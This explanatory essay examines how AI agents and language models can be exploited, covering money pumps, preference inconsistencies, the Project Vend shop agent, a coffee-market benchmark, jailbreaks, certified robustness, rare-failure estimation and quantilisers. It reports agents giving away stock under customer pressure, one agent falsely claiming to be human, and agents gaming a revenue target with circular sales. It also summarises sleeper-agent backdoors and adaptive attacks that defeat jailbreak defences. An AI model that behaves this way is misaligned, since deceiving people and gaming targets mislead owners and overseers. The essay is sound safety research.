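Circular preferences can cost an agent money without limit. Suppose the shop agent prefers camera A to camera B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by more than a dollar, and it owns C. A trader offers B for C and 1 dollar, and the agent accepts. It then pays another dollar to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. The agent has its original camera back and is 3 dollars poorer, although it regarded every swap as an improvement. This cycle is called a money pump, and a hundred rounds of it would cost the agent 300 dollars.

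An agent that assigns each camera one fixed value can't have cyclic preferences, because no numbers satisfy $V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A)$. But this consistency protects it only from exploits that rely on a cycle. The shop agent that overvalued old cameras had consistent preferences and still lost 20 dollars on each trade-in.

Economists use a consumer's past purchases to estimate how much money a trader could have extracted from that consumer. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer paid 11 for one bundle of goods when a second bundle would have cost 8. Later, at different prices, the same consumer paid 9 for the second bundle when the first would have cost 7. The consumer chose the more expensive bundle both times, so the two purchases suggest opposite preferences. A trader who bought both bundles at their lower prices, for 15 in total, and sold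 them to the consumer at the prices the consumer paid, for 20 in total, would have made 5.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how often language models' preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. The rate was below 1 percent in the largest models of early 2025, compared with 25 percent for an agent that settles each comparison by tossing a coin. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would leave more than 20,000 cycles for a trader to look for.

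A trader may not gain much from these cycles. In people, intransitive choices mostly involve options of nearly equal value, which an agent would pay only a tiny fee to swap. If that is also true of language models, a trader would have to repeat the cycle many times to make much money, and an agent that remembers its earlier trades could notice that it keeps getting the same camera back.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured inconsistencies in dollars. They described a customer's tastes to six models and asked them to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on the customer's behalf. In some questions, the models had to state the most the customer would pay for an item. In others, they had to state how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

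Suppose a model values a midday flight at 25 dollars more than an evening one, and a morning flight at 15 dollars more than a midday one. If it compares morning with evening directly, the difference should be 40 dollars. If its answer is 30, a trader could sell it the two upgrades for nearly 40 dollars, buy the morning flight back for an evening flight and a little over 30 dollars, and make up to 10 dollars a round. Ford and colleagues looked for this kind of gap, and also for gaps between the direct comparison and the separate prices. The table gives the shares of comparisons in which the difference was larger than chance variation would explain.

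| Model | Sum of steps differs from direct comparison | Separate prices differ from direct comparison | Separate prices and direct comparison favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

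Qwen's low figures don't necessarily mean it was the most consistent, because noisy answers make a real difference harder to detect. On hotel rooms, even the best-fitting single set of values missed its answers by 45 percent of the price on average, the worst result of the six.

In an additional test on four cases, splitting a change into 8 or 16 steps produced a larger gap for every model than splitting it into two. A trader might therefore gain by offering many small upgrades instead of one large one.

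These are the ingredients of a money pump, but Ford and colleagues didn't trade with the models. They put each question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't notice a contradiction. They also didn't check whether a model would reverse a swap at the same price. They had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are known to depend on how the question is asked.

### A test for the cause of a bad deal

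An agent may accept a losing deal because it has a false belief, for example about what the goods cost. It may also know the facts and still rate the deal as good, which is a fault in valuation. Or it may rate the deal as bad and accept it anyway because somebody asked, which is deference. The owner loses the same amount in each case, but the remedies differ. Better access to the accounts helps correct false beliefs, and requiring approval for large discounts helps limit deference. A fault in valuation probably requires retraining.

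Language models allow a test that Go programs don't, because one can tell them things. Nobody can explain to KataGo that its ring of stones is in danger. With a shopkeeping agent, an owner could proceed like this:

1. Take a losing deal from the agent's records and restore everything the agent had read up to that point.
2. Add the true facts, such as what the item cost, what it would fetch elsewhere, and whether the customer has any authority over the shop. If the agent now refuses, a false belief was at least part of the cause.
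3. If it still accepts, remove the customer and present the same deal as an entry in the accounts that the agent may approve or reject. If it rejects the entry, it was deferring to the customer. If it approves the entry, the fault lies in its valuation.
4. Run each version many times, since the answers vary, and include some profitable deals to check that the added facts haven't simply made the agent refuse everything.

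The test has two weak points. An agent that suddenly reads that an item cost 40 dollars and the customer is offering 30 may take this as a hint to refuse. It is also hard to distinguish clearly between deference and valuation. If training has taught a model to please whoever it is talking to, the model may value a happy customer more than the owner's money. It would then reject the deal once the customer was gone, even though its values had not changed.

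### Shops run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put a language model in charge of a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices and chose the stock. It could search the web, take notes and talk to customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of these instructions.

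The shop lost money over the month. According to the news site The Decoder, Claudius sold goods below cost and gave discounts. Anthropic says mischievous employees goaded it into selling items, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Some of these sales were probably exploits, since employees who enjoy getting an agent to sell at a loss will repeat whatever works. But we can't tell from the losses alone why Claudius agreed to them. It may not have known what a cube cost when it quoted a price, and the episode with the blazer shows that its beliefs could be badly wrong. Or it may have known and given in. The published instructions didn't include granting customers' wishes, but developers train assistants to help the person they are talking to, who in a shop is usually the customer.

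For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model, added a second agent named Seymour Cash as chief executive to set business goals and approve strategies, and made other changes. The Decoder reports that direct discounts fell by about 80 percent, giveaways fell by half, and the shop went on to make money, though the publication describes Seymour Cash's results as mixed.

If the manager caused the drop in discounts, that might suggest Claudius had mostly been giving in, because a manager who brings no new information about costs can help against deference but not much against false beliefs. The model and other parts of the set-up also changed, though, and a better model might have kept better track of its costs. Separating the causes would require replaying the first phase's bad sales with the correct costs added.

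Anthropic also lent a vending machine to *The Wall Street Journal*, where the columnist Joanna Stern and her colleagues tried it out, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Claudius started with $1,000, according to Briefly's news summary *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius refused inappropriate requests at first, but became less strict once some 70 journalists had access to it on Slack. After about 140 messages, the reporter Katherine Long persuaded it to hold an economic experiment called the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All".

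According to the *Journal* article quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that people had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". It also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. The machine lost hundreds of dollars.

An error about costs can't explain the giveaways, since a price of zero is below any cost. But Claudius could have held some other false belief, such as that free goods would bring in paying customers later, or that the newspaper had approved the experiment. One could test this by telling it that the owner had approved nothing and that nobody would spend more afterwards. If it still gave the stock away, the cause would be deference or its valuation.

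The risk also grows with the number of customers. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking the agent into a giveaway, and 70 people make 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 percent. In a shared channel, everyone else can then copy the successful attempt. An owner who had tested the agent with 20 attempts would have had only about a 2 percent chance of seeing it fail.

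### Firms that trade with each other

In these shops the exploiters were people, but *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that trade with other agents. Its simulated coffee market has two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. An agent runs each firm for 90 days, starting with $7,000 and some stock, and tries to maximise the firm's net income. The agents make offers and send each other non-binding messages.

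The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms at a lower reasoning effort than the tested models. Results are averages of three runs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of goods sold.

| Roaster run by | Net income (dollars) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5,577 | 24% |
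| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,559 | 28% |
| A fixed set of rules | 3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −210 | 8% |
| A program that only waits | −2,806 | – |

The most successful agents sold at higher prices, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also paid far less for its beans. It kept 52 of every 100 dollars in sales after paying for the goods, while Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 8, although both dealt with firms run by the same model.

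Thin margins like these could result from exploitation. A supplier that tries several prices and keeps charging the highest one the roaster accepts is selecting for the roaster's mistakes. But the roaster may also have made ordinary mistakes, such as buying at the wrong time or misjudging demand. Sugiura and colleagues designed the market to mislead agents in at least one way. One farm ships reliably, while the other produces more cheaply but often delivers late or too little, and the agents have to find this out for themselves. Rerunning the market with this information in the instructions would show how much of the weaker agents' losses came from not knowing it.

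In another experiment, Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra then proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. If two firms sell each other the same 100 bags of coffee at $50 a bag, each records $5,000 in revenue and neither gains anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

The goods go round in a circle, as in a money pump, but neither agent is being fooled. The firm that accepts knows what the trade is for, so telling it the facts would change nothing. The two agents are exploiting their target, which makes this reward hacking, and it misleads anyone who relies on the revenue figures. The refusals show that a target alone doesn't force an agent to cheat. An agent that pursues its target too literally can be harmless until it meets a partner willing to trade in circles, so testing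 one agent alone would miss the problem.

### What jailbreaks show

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Developers have worked for years to prevent them, but people have kept finding new ones, often within days of a model's release.

In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argued that this shows what models have really learned to pursue. It considers only requests that are plainly harmful, and reasons as follows:

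1. Developers trained the models to refuse such requests, and no rater marked a harmful answer as good, so the training signal pointed the right way.
2. The models know that the requests are harmful, apparently even while they comply.
3. They still comply when the input is unlike those in their safety training.
4. So they have not adopted the rule against helping people do serious harm, but narrower rules that produced the same refusals in training.

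This would be a case of proxy alignment, like the agent that learned to value red things instead of doors. The post also uses it to argue against the hope that capable models will pick up human values because human writing is full of them. Not helping people do obvious harm is a simple rule, common in the training text and heavily reinforced afterwards. If models fail to learn even this rule properly, the post argues, there is little reason to expect them to learn more complicated values by default.

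One commenter replied that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, not how perfect it has to be. Another argued that many jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be right, so the model's moral judgement is sound and its mistake is believing the story. A third objected that most jailbreaks don't depend on the model believing anything false. None of them had figures, though one pointed out that researchers could use collections of real jailbreaks to determine how common each type is.

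The test for bad deals would help here as well. If a model refuses once it learns that the story is false, the jailbreak exploited a belief. If it still complies, the cause lies elsewhere, though not necessarily in the model's values. Some of the attacks on walking robots changed what the robot did without going through its value estimates, and a jailbreak could likewise trigger a habit of complying. The post claims that models know the rule and break it anyway, which such a habit would explain as well as a misaligned objective would.

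By the developers' standard, a jailbroken model is clearly making an error, and the user has searched for it. Some people regard jailbreaks as misuse rather than misalignment because the model is doing what its user wants, which by that standard is not an error. The model is exploitable whoever is to blame, just as a person with excellent values can still lose money to a con artist.

Another argument is that a language model can play many characters rather than being a single agent, so a jailbreak may bring out a different character without changing the default assistant's values. Experiments by Gilg and colleagues give this some support, since a role prompt alone reversed the model's ratings of harmful and harmless tasks. The post's author replies that the safety of the whole model is what matters, and that an aligned character gives little protection if a user can replace it so easily.

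Jailbreaks are strong evidence against any claim that a model behaves well on every input. They are much weaker evidence about its average behaviour, because the people who find them may try many inputs and report the ones that work. A model could refuse harmful requests from nearly all users and still fail whenever somebody searches long enough. The post therefore makes a better case against assuming that errors won't be exploited than against the view that models mostly learn what their training text conveys and their trainers intend.

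## Whether exploits can be ruled out

A developer who claims to have ruled out exploits could mean four different things:

| Claim | How a developer can support it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit exists | Compute the best possible opponent | Someone acts outside the rules used in the computation |
| No exploit exists in a stated set of inputs | Prove a limit that holds for the whole set | Someone uses an input outside the set |
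| Exploits are rarer than a stated rate | Test or estimate on random inputs | Someone makes the rare inputs common |
| A search of stated strength found no exploit | Attack the system | Someone searches longer, or differently |

Evidence that strongly supports one of these claims may not support another at all. For example, a model might fail in only one of a billion random tests and still fail every time somebody types a particular password.

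### A nearly unexploitable poker strategy

Poker has come closest to a proof that no exploit exists. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players bet on hidden cards, with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy that gives the probability of each action at every decision point. The game has about 319 trillion decision points, or 13.8 trillion after merging those equivalent by symmetry. Because the strategy covers all of them, it never has to extrapolate as a learned value model does.

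The program found the strategy by playing against itself. At every decision point, it kept a running total of its regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have won by taking that action. It then chose actions in proportion to their regrets, so it chose an action with a regret of 3 three times as often as one with a regret of 1. Older versions of this method let the totals fall below zero, so an action that had long looked bad took many rounds to recover. The new algorithm, CFR+, keeps every total at zero or above, so the program tries an action again as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each.

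Bowling and colleagues then computed the best response to the finished strategy. It would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds (the unit of stakes) per game, or about one cent if a big blind is 10 dollars. Someone who played this best response perfectly for 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. Luck matters so much in poker that this player would still have about a 6 percent chance of being behind at the end. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably distinguish their strategy from a perfect one in a lifetime of play. An exploit still exists, and its expected winnings over that lifetime are about 600,000 dollars at those stakes.

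The history of CFR+ shows the advantage of checking the result and not just the method. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm noticed that the proof that CFR+ approaches an equilibrium used a theorem whose conditions the algorithm did not meet. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof. The poker result had never depended on it, because Bowling and colleagues had measured the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

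That measurement covers every deal and every legal bet, but not play that breaks the rules. An opponent who saw the hidden cards through a software fault would win far more than a cent a game.

The guarantee also requires a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so either pair of choices is an equilibrium. A driver who keeps left because it is part of an equilibrium will still crash into one who keeps right. In a three-player game, two players can also cooperate against the third.

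The shop agent meets neither condition. Customers can propose deals that nobody has listed, and a deal that is good for the customer may be good for the shop too. The owner could still look for a policy that never loses money, but the only policy certain to achieve that might be to refuse every deal.

Larger games bring the value model back. No-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, is about as large as Go. According to Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, computing an exact best response for it was not feasible. The program in *DeepStack* (2017) plays this game by repeatedly solving the part just ahead and estimating the value of what comes after. Its exploitability is at most

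$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt{T}} + (2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon$$

Here $d$ is the number of times the program re-solves the game, $T$ is the number of rounds of calculation each time, $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the error of the value estimates, and $k$ and $j$ are constants that depend on the game. More calculation shrinks the first term but not the second, which is $7j\varepsilon$ when $d=3$. The limit $\varepsilon$ must hold wherever the program uses its estimates, including in positions an opponent has steered it into, so a small average error is not enough, as with the bound for greedy agents.

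### Certificates for a stated set of inputs

A certificate is a proof that a model's output or performance stays within a limit for every input in a stated set. Interval bounds are a simple way to obtain one. The method starts with the lowest and highest value each input number could take, then works out how low or high the numbers in each successive layer could be.

It is easy to check whether a seller can exploit the shop agent that judged cameras by 1,000 brightness values, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the seller can change each value by at most 0.001, the estimate can move by at most 0.1. An estimate of −0.4 then stays between −0.5 and −0.3, so the agent provably refuses the camera whatever the seller does within that limit. If the seller can change each value by up to 0.01, the estimate can be anywhere from −1.4 to 0.6. The proof then fails because the seller can get the camera accepted.

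In a deeper network, the proof can fail even if no attack exists. Suppose a network computes the same number between 0 and 1 twice and subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval bounds ignore the fact that the copies are equal and allow any result from −1 to 1. This extra width builds up over many layers, so developers usually have to train a network specifically to keep its intervals narrow.

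Randomised smoothing avoids following numbers through the layers. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy version and returns the most common answer. If one answer is common enough, no small change to the original input can alter the result. For a choice between two answers, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the probability of the more common answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the radius is about 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

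Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certified correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test photographs from the ImageNet collection. A photograph of the usual size for such a network has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spread a change of 0.5 evenly over them could move each by only about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to reward models, treating the comparison of two responses as a choice between two classes.

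An agent makes many decisions in a row, and an attacker can adapt to each. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore adds noise to every observation and bounds the total reward. If the noisy agent reaches a certain score with probability $p$, it still does so under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\right)$$

where $B$ limits the size of all the attacker's changes over the whole episode. For an agent that reaches the score in 95 percent of runs without an attack, this gives:

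| Attacker's total change, relative to the noise ($B/\sigma$) | Guaranteed share of runs that reach the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |

The guarantee weakens quickly as a game gets longer. Kos and Song disrupted a Pong agent by changing each pixel of a 42-by-42 image by 0.001. This change has a size of 0.042 in one frame, but about 1.33 over 1,000 frames. To keep the 74 percent guarantee over 1,000 frames, the designers would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.33 to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An agent could hardly play with that much noise. It is much easier to guard against an attacker who can alter only a few frames.

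Other methods give different guarantees. *CROP* (2021) gives lower limits for the average total reward and for any chosen percentile of it. It also smooths each state separately to get a lower limit that holds absolutely. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a lower limit for the average total reward directly, by solving an optimisation problem.

These certificates for agents cover altered observations, but not an opponent who makes an unusual legal move or a customer who brings a new kind of deal, because those change the situation itself and not just the agent's view of it. A stable decision can also be a bad one. For example, an agent that overvalues old cameras might provably accept one under every small alteration of its photograph.

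### What random tests can show

Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random inputs and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.0003, but a rate just under that would still produce almost 300 failures in a million uses. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

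This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it no longer applies when someone chooses the inputs. An exploiter who knows one input on which the model fails can use it in every attempt.

A language model's answers are random too, so testing each question once can be misleading. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, picking the most likely word at each step, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A user who can keep asking can therefore exploit the model without clever wording.

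Collecting 10,000 answers to every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling:

1. They add a direction to the model's internal activations that makes it more willing to give harmful answers.
2. They sample answers from this unsafe version, which stays close to the original because they mix the two or switch back to the original after the first few words.
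3. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives the same ones with probability 0.2. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.0005, and the weighted average is 0.0001. By contrast, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5 percent chance of including even one harmful answer. In tests, the method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

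The estimate can still be too low if the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a measured rate of 0.0001 may be entirely due to its mistakes. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

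A developer also needs to know how likely a bad answer is on questions nobody has asked yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of questions each have at least a 0.0001 chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least a 0.001 chance. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. Two more increases give −3.9, or a probability of about 2 percent for the riskiest of 100,000 questions.

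Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Such forecasts show how risk grows with the number of users, but not how much a determined exploiter can add to it.

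### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied whether failure rates too small to measure by random testing can still be estimated. They estimated how often small language models rate a particular word as the most likely next one, on inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. One type of method searches for inputs that produce the word, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Both types did better than plain sampling, and the search methods did best.

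One of the extrapolation methods splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. Ten thousand inputs yield 100 million combinations, so the method can detect events far rarer than one in 10,000. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because it treats the two parts as independent when they are not. The search methods often underestimated the probability of the rarest words, returning zero because they found no input that produced the word.

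Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event in stages. If one set of activations in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, then an event that takes nine stages to reach has a probability of one in a billion. At each stage, the method discards the sets that miss the threshold and creates variations of the rest. These variations come from an approximate model of the activations, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that model.

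When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better than the strongest older method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a model with two. The older method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Someone trying to rule out exploits would usually prefer overestimates, since a false alarm takes some auditing time but an estimate of zero can hide a real failure.

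The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked, hopes to estimate failure rates from a network's structure instead of by running it on inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get $10^{-18}$, whereas estimating the catastrophe's probability by sampling it directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples. If the events always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, so the method depends on getting the structure right.

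ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success on untrained networks with random weights. Using as much computation as $N$ random tests, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30 percent. It relies on regularities of random weights that training destroys. ARC's *AlgZoo* says that matching random sampling on a model with only 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

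Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would apply to only one distribution of inputs. It could still help against an exploiter who can change that distribution only to a limited degree. If the failure rate is one in a billion and nobody can make any input more than 1,000 times as frequent as before, the new rate is at most one in a million.

### Attacking a system and training on the failures

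Developers can also look for exploits themselves. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at the research organisation Redwood Research in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model added one sentence to each short story, and a classifier had to block every sentence in which a character got hurt, with a missed injury standing in for a catastrophe.

They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one:

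1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to notice, which produced about 1,500 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, which produced about 12,500 more.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. This produced another 4,900.

Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they took 26 minutes with it and 44 without it. The remaining failures were also less blatant, with more injuries that the text implied. But at a wage of $30 an hour, the training raised the cost of finding a failure with the tool from $6.50 to only $13.

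The improvement from adversarial training would not have shown up in an ordinary test. On random stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. It kept this rate low by being very cautious, so it also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. Human judges still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the story generator could try again after a sentence was blocked.

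Redwood's researchers later described their results as somewhat weak. They also noted that the classifier could fail just because it didn't understand that a scene involved an injury. Experiments of this kind therefore provide little evidence about a system that understands the harm but values the wrong thing.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training stopped the models from misbehaving on the prompts that attackers had found, but they still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger, which the training had taught them to recognise more precisely. Since the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

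How much a failed attack proves depends on how the attacker searched. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The defended Go programs had failed in the same way when researchers trained new opponents against them.

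*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a single method that would get an early guarded version of Claude to answer most of a set of forbidden questions in detail. None succeeded, but this version also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a public trial, and within about a week four people had passed every level. The first result suggests that such a method was hard to find for the early version, but it doesn't show that none existed.

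ARC would like to combine attacking the model with estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In its scheme, one process keeps shifting the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes more likely, while another trains the model to make them less likely on that distribution. If the developers could estimate these probabilities without waiting for a failure, training could correct a mistake before anyone had found an example of it. The scheme also needs a detector that recognises catastrophes. Like any other grader, the detector can be exploited, and ARC points out that a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it.

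### Impossibility results and their assumptions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some guarantees are impossible when an agent's observed reward may differ from the true one. If any pattern of true rewards and any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

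Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world then has a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped, so each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$. The corruption there makes the agent observe the same rewards as in the original world, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $H$ and $L$ be the highest and lowest average reward that any policy can earn in the original world, and let $g$ be what the agent earns there. The agent falls short of the best policy by $H-g$ in the original world and by $g-L$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $H-L$, so at least one of them is at least $(H-L)/2$.

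The proof allows the corruption to be arbitrary. Everitt and colleagues also show that the agent can do much better if it learns about each state from several sources and few of them are corrupt. If five sources report on the same state and at most two are wrong, the majority is right. The shop owner could similarly have several independent dealers value the cameras, provided they don't all rely on the same faulty price list.

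*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. A prompt acts as evidence about which part is producing the text. If the prompt is more typical of the bad part, the continuation shifts towards the bad part, and a long enough prompt of this kind can make that part dominate.

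For example, suppose the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence multiplies its odds by about 2.7. After 14 sentences its odds are slightly better than even, and after 19 its probability exceeds 99 percent. Further training might make the initial weight a million times smaller, or one in a trillion, but a prompt twice as long, with 28 sentences, would still bring the odds to even.

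The theorem requires that the two parts would write distinguishable text and that the user can supply a long enough prompt. It therefore does not rule out defences such as limiting prompt length, adding filters outside the model, or training the model until the bad part is completely removed. How well a mixture describes a real network is also uncertain, although role prompts do affect a model's preferences, which suggests that the idea has some basis.

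Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client and builds in a backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, a client who can only query the classifier has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained one. For certain types of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from a client who can read all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume, as cryptography generally does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

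This also limits certificates. Suppose a practical program certified only networks whose answers stay the same under any small change to the input. It would have to reject the network with the backdoor, because every input has a small change that alters that network's answer. But if no practical program can tell that network from the honest one, the certifying program would have to reject the honest network too, however robust it was.

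The result concerns weaknesses hidden on purpose. It doesn't show that errors left by ordinary training are equally hard to find, and attackers often find those quickly. A client might supervise the training or use the classifier differently. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding noise to the inputs, which can disable some backdoors even if no one detects them.

### Limiting what an exploit can do

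Developers who can't find every error can still limit how strongly optimisation selects for the errors that remain. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that uses its value model to rank options from a base distribution and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of taking the option with the highest estimate. The base distribution could be, for example, the actions a person might take.

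No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm from the agent's choice is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from a random draw from that distribution, for any kind of harm and however wrong the value model is. If one option in a million is disastrous and the agent picks at random from the top 1 percent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. By choosing $q$, the designers fix in advance the largest possible frequency ratio in the earlier bounds.

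The earlier example with rare large errors, in which one estimate in 1,000 was far too high, shows what this can gain. With 10,000 options, the results are roughly:

| How the agent chooses | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.4 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Always the highest estimate | 0.0 |

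About ten of the 10,000 options are badly overestimated. They make up a tenth of the top 1 percent but usually most of the top 0.1 percent. The designers therefore have to choose $q$ well above the share of such errors, but they may not know that share.

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for corrupted rewards. Suppose 10,000 states have observed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at most 100 of these rewards are false. An agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward may get a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random from the top 1,000 states has at least a 90 percent chance of a true reward of 0.9 or more, so its average true reward is at least 0.81.

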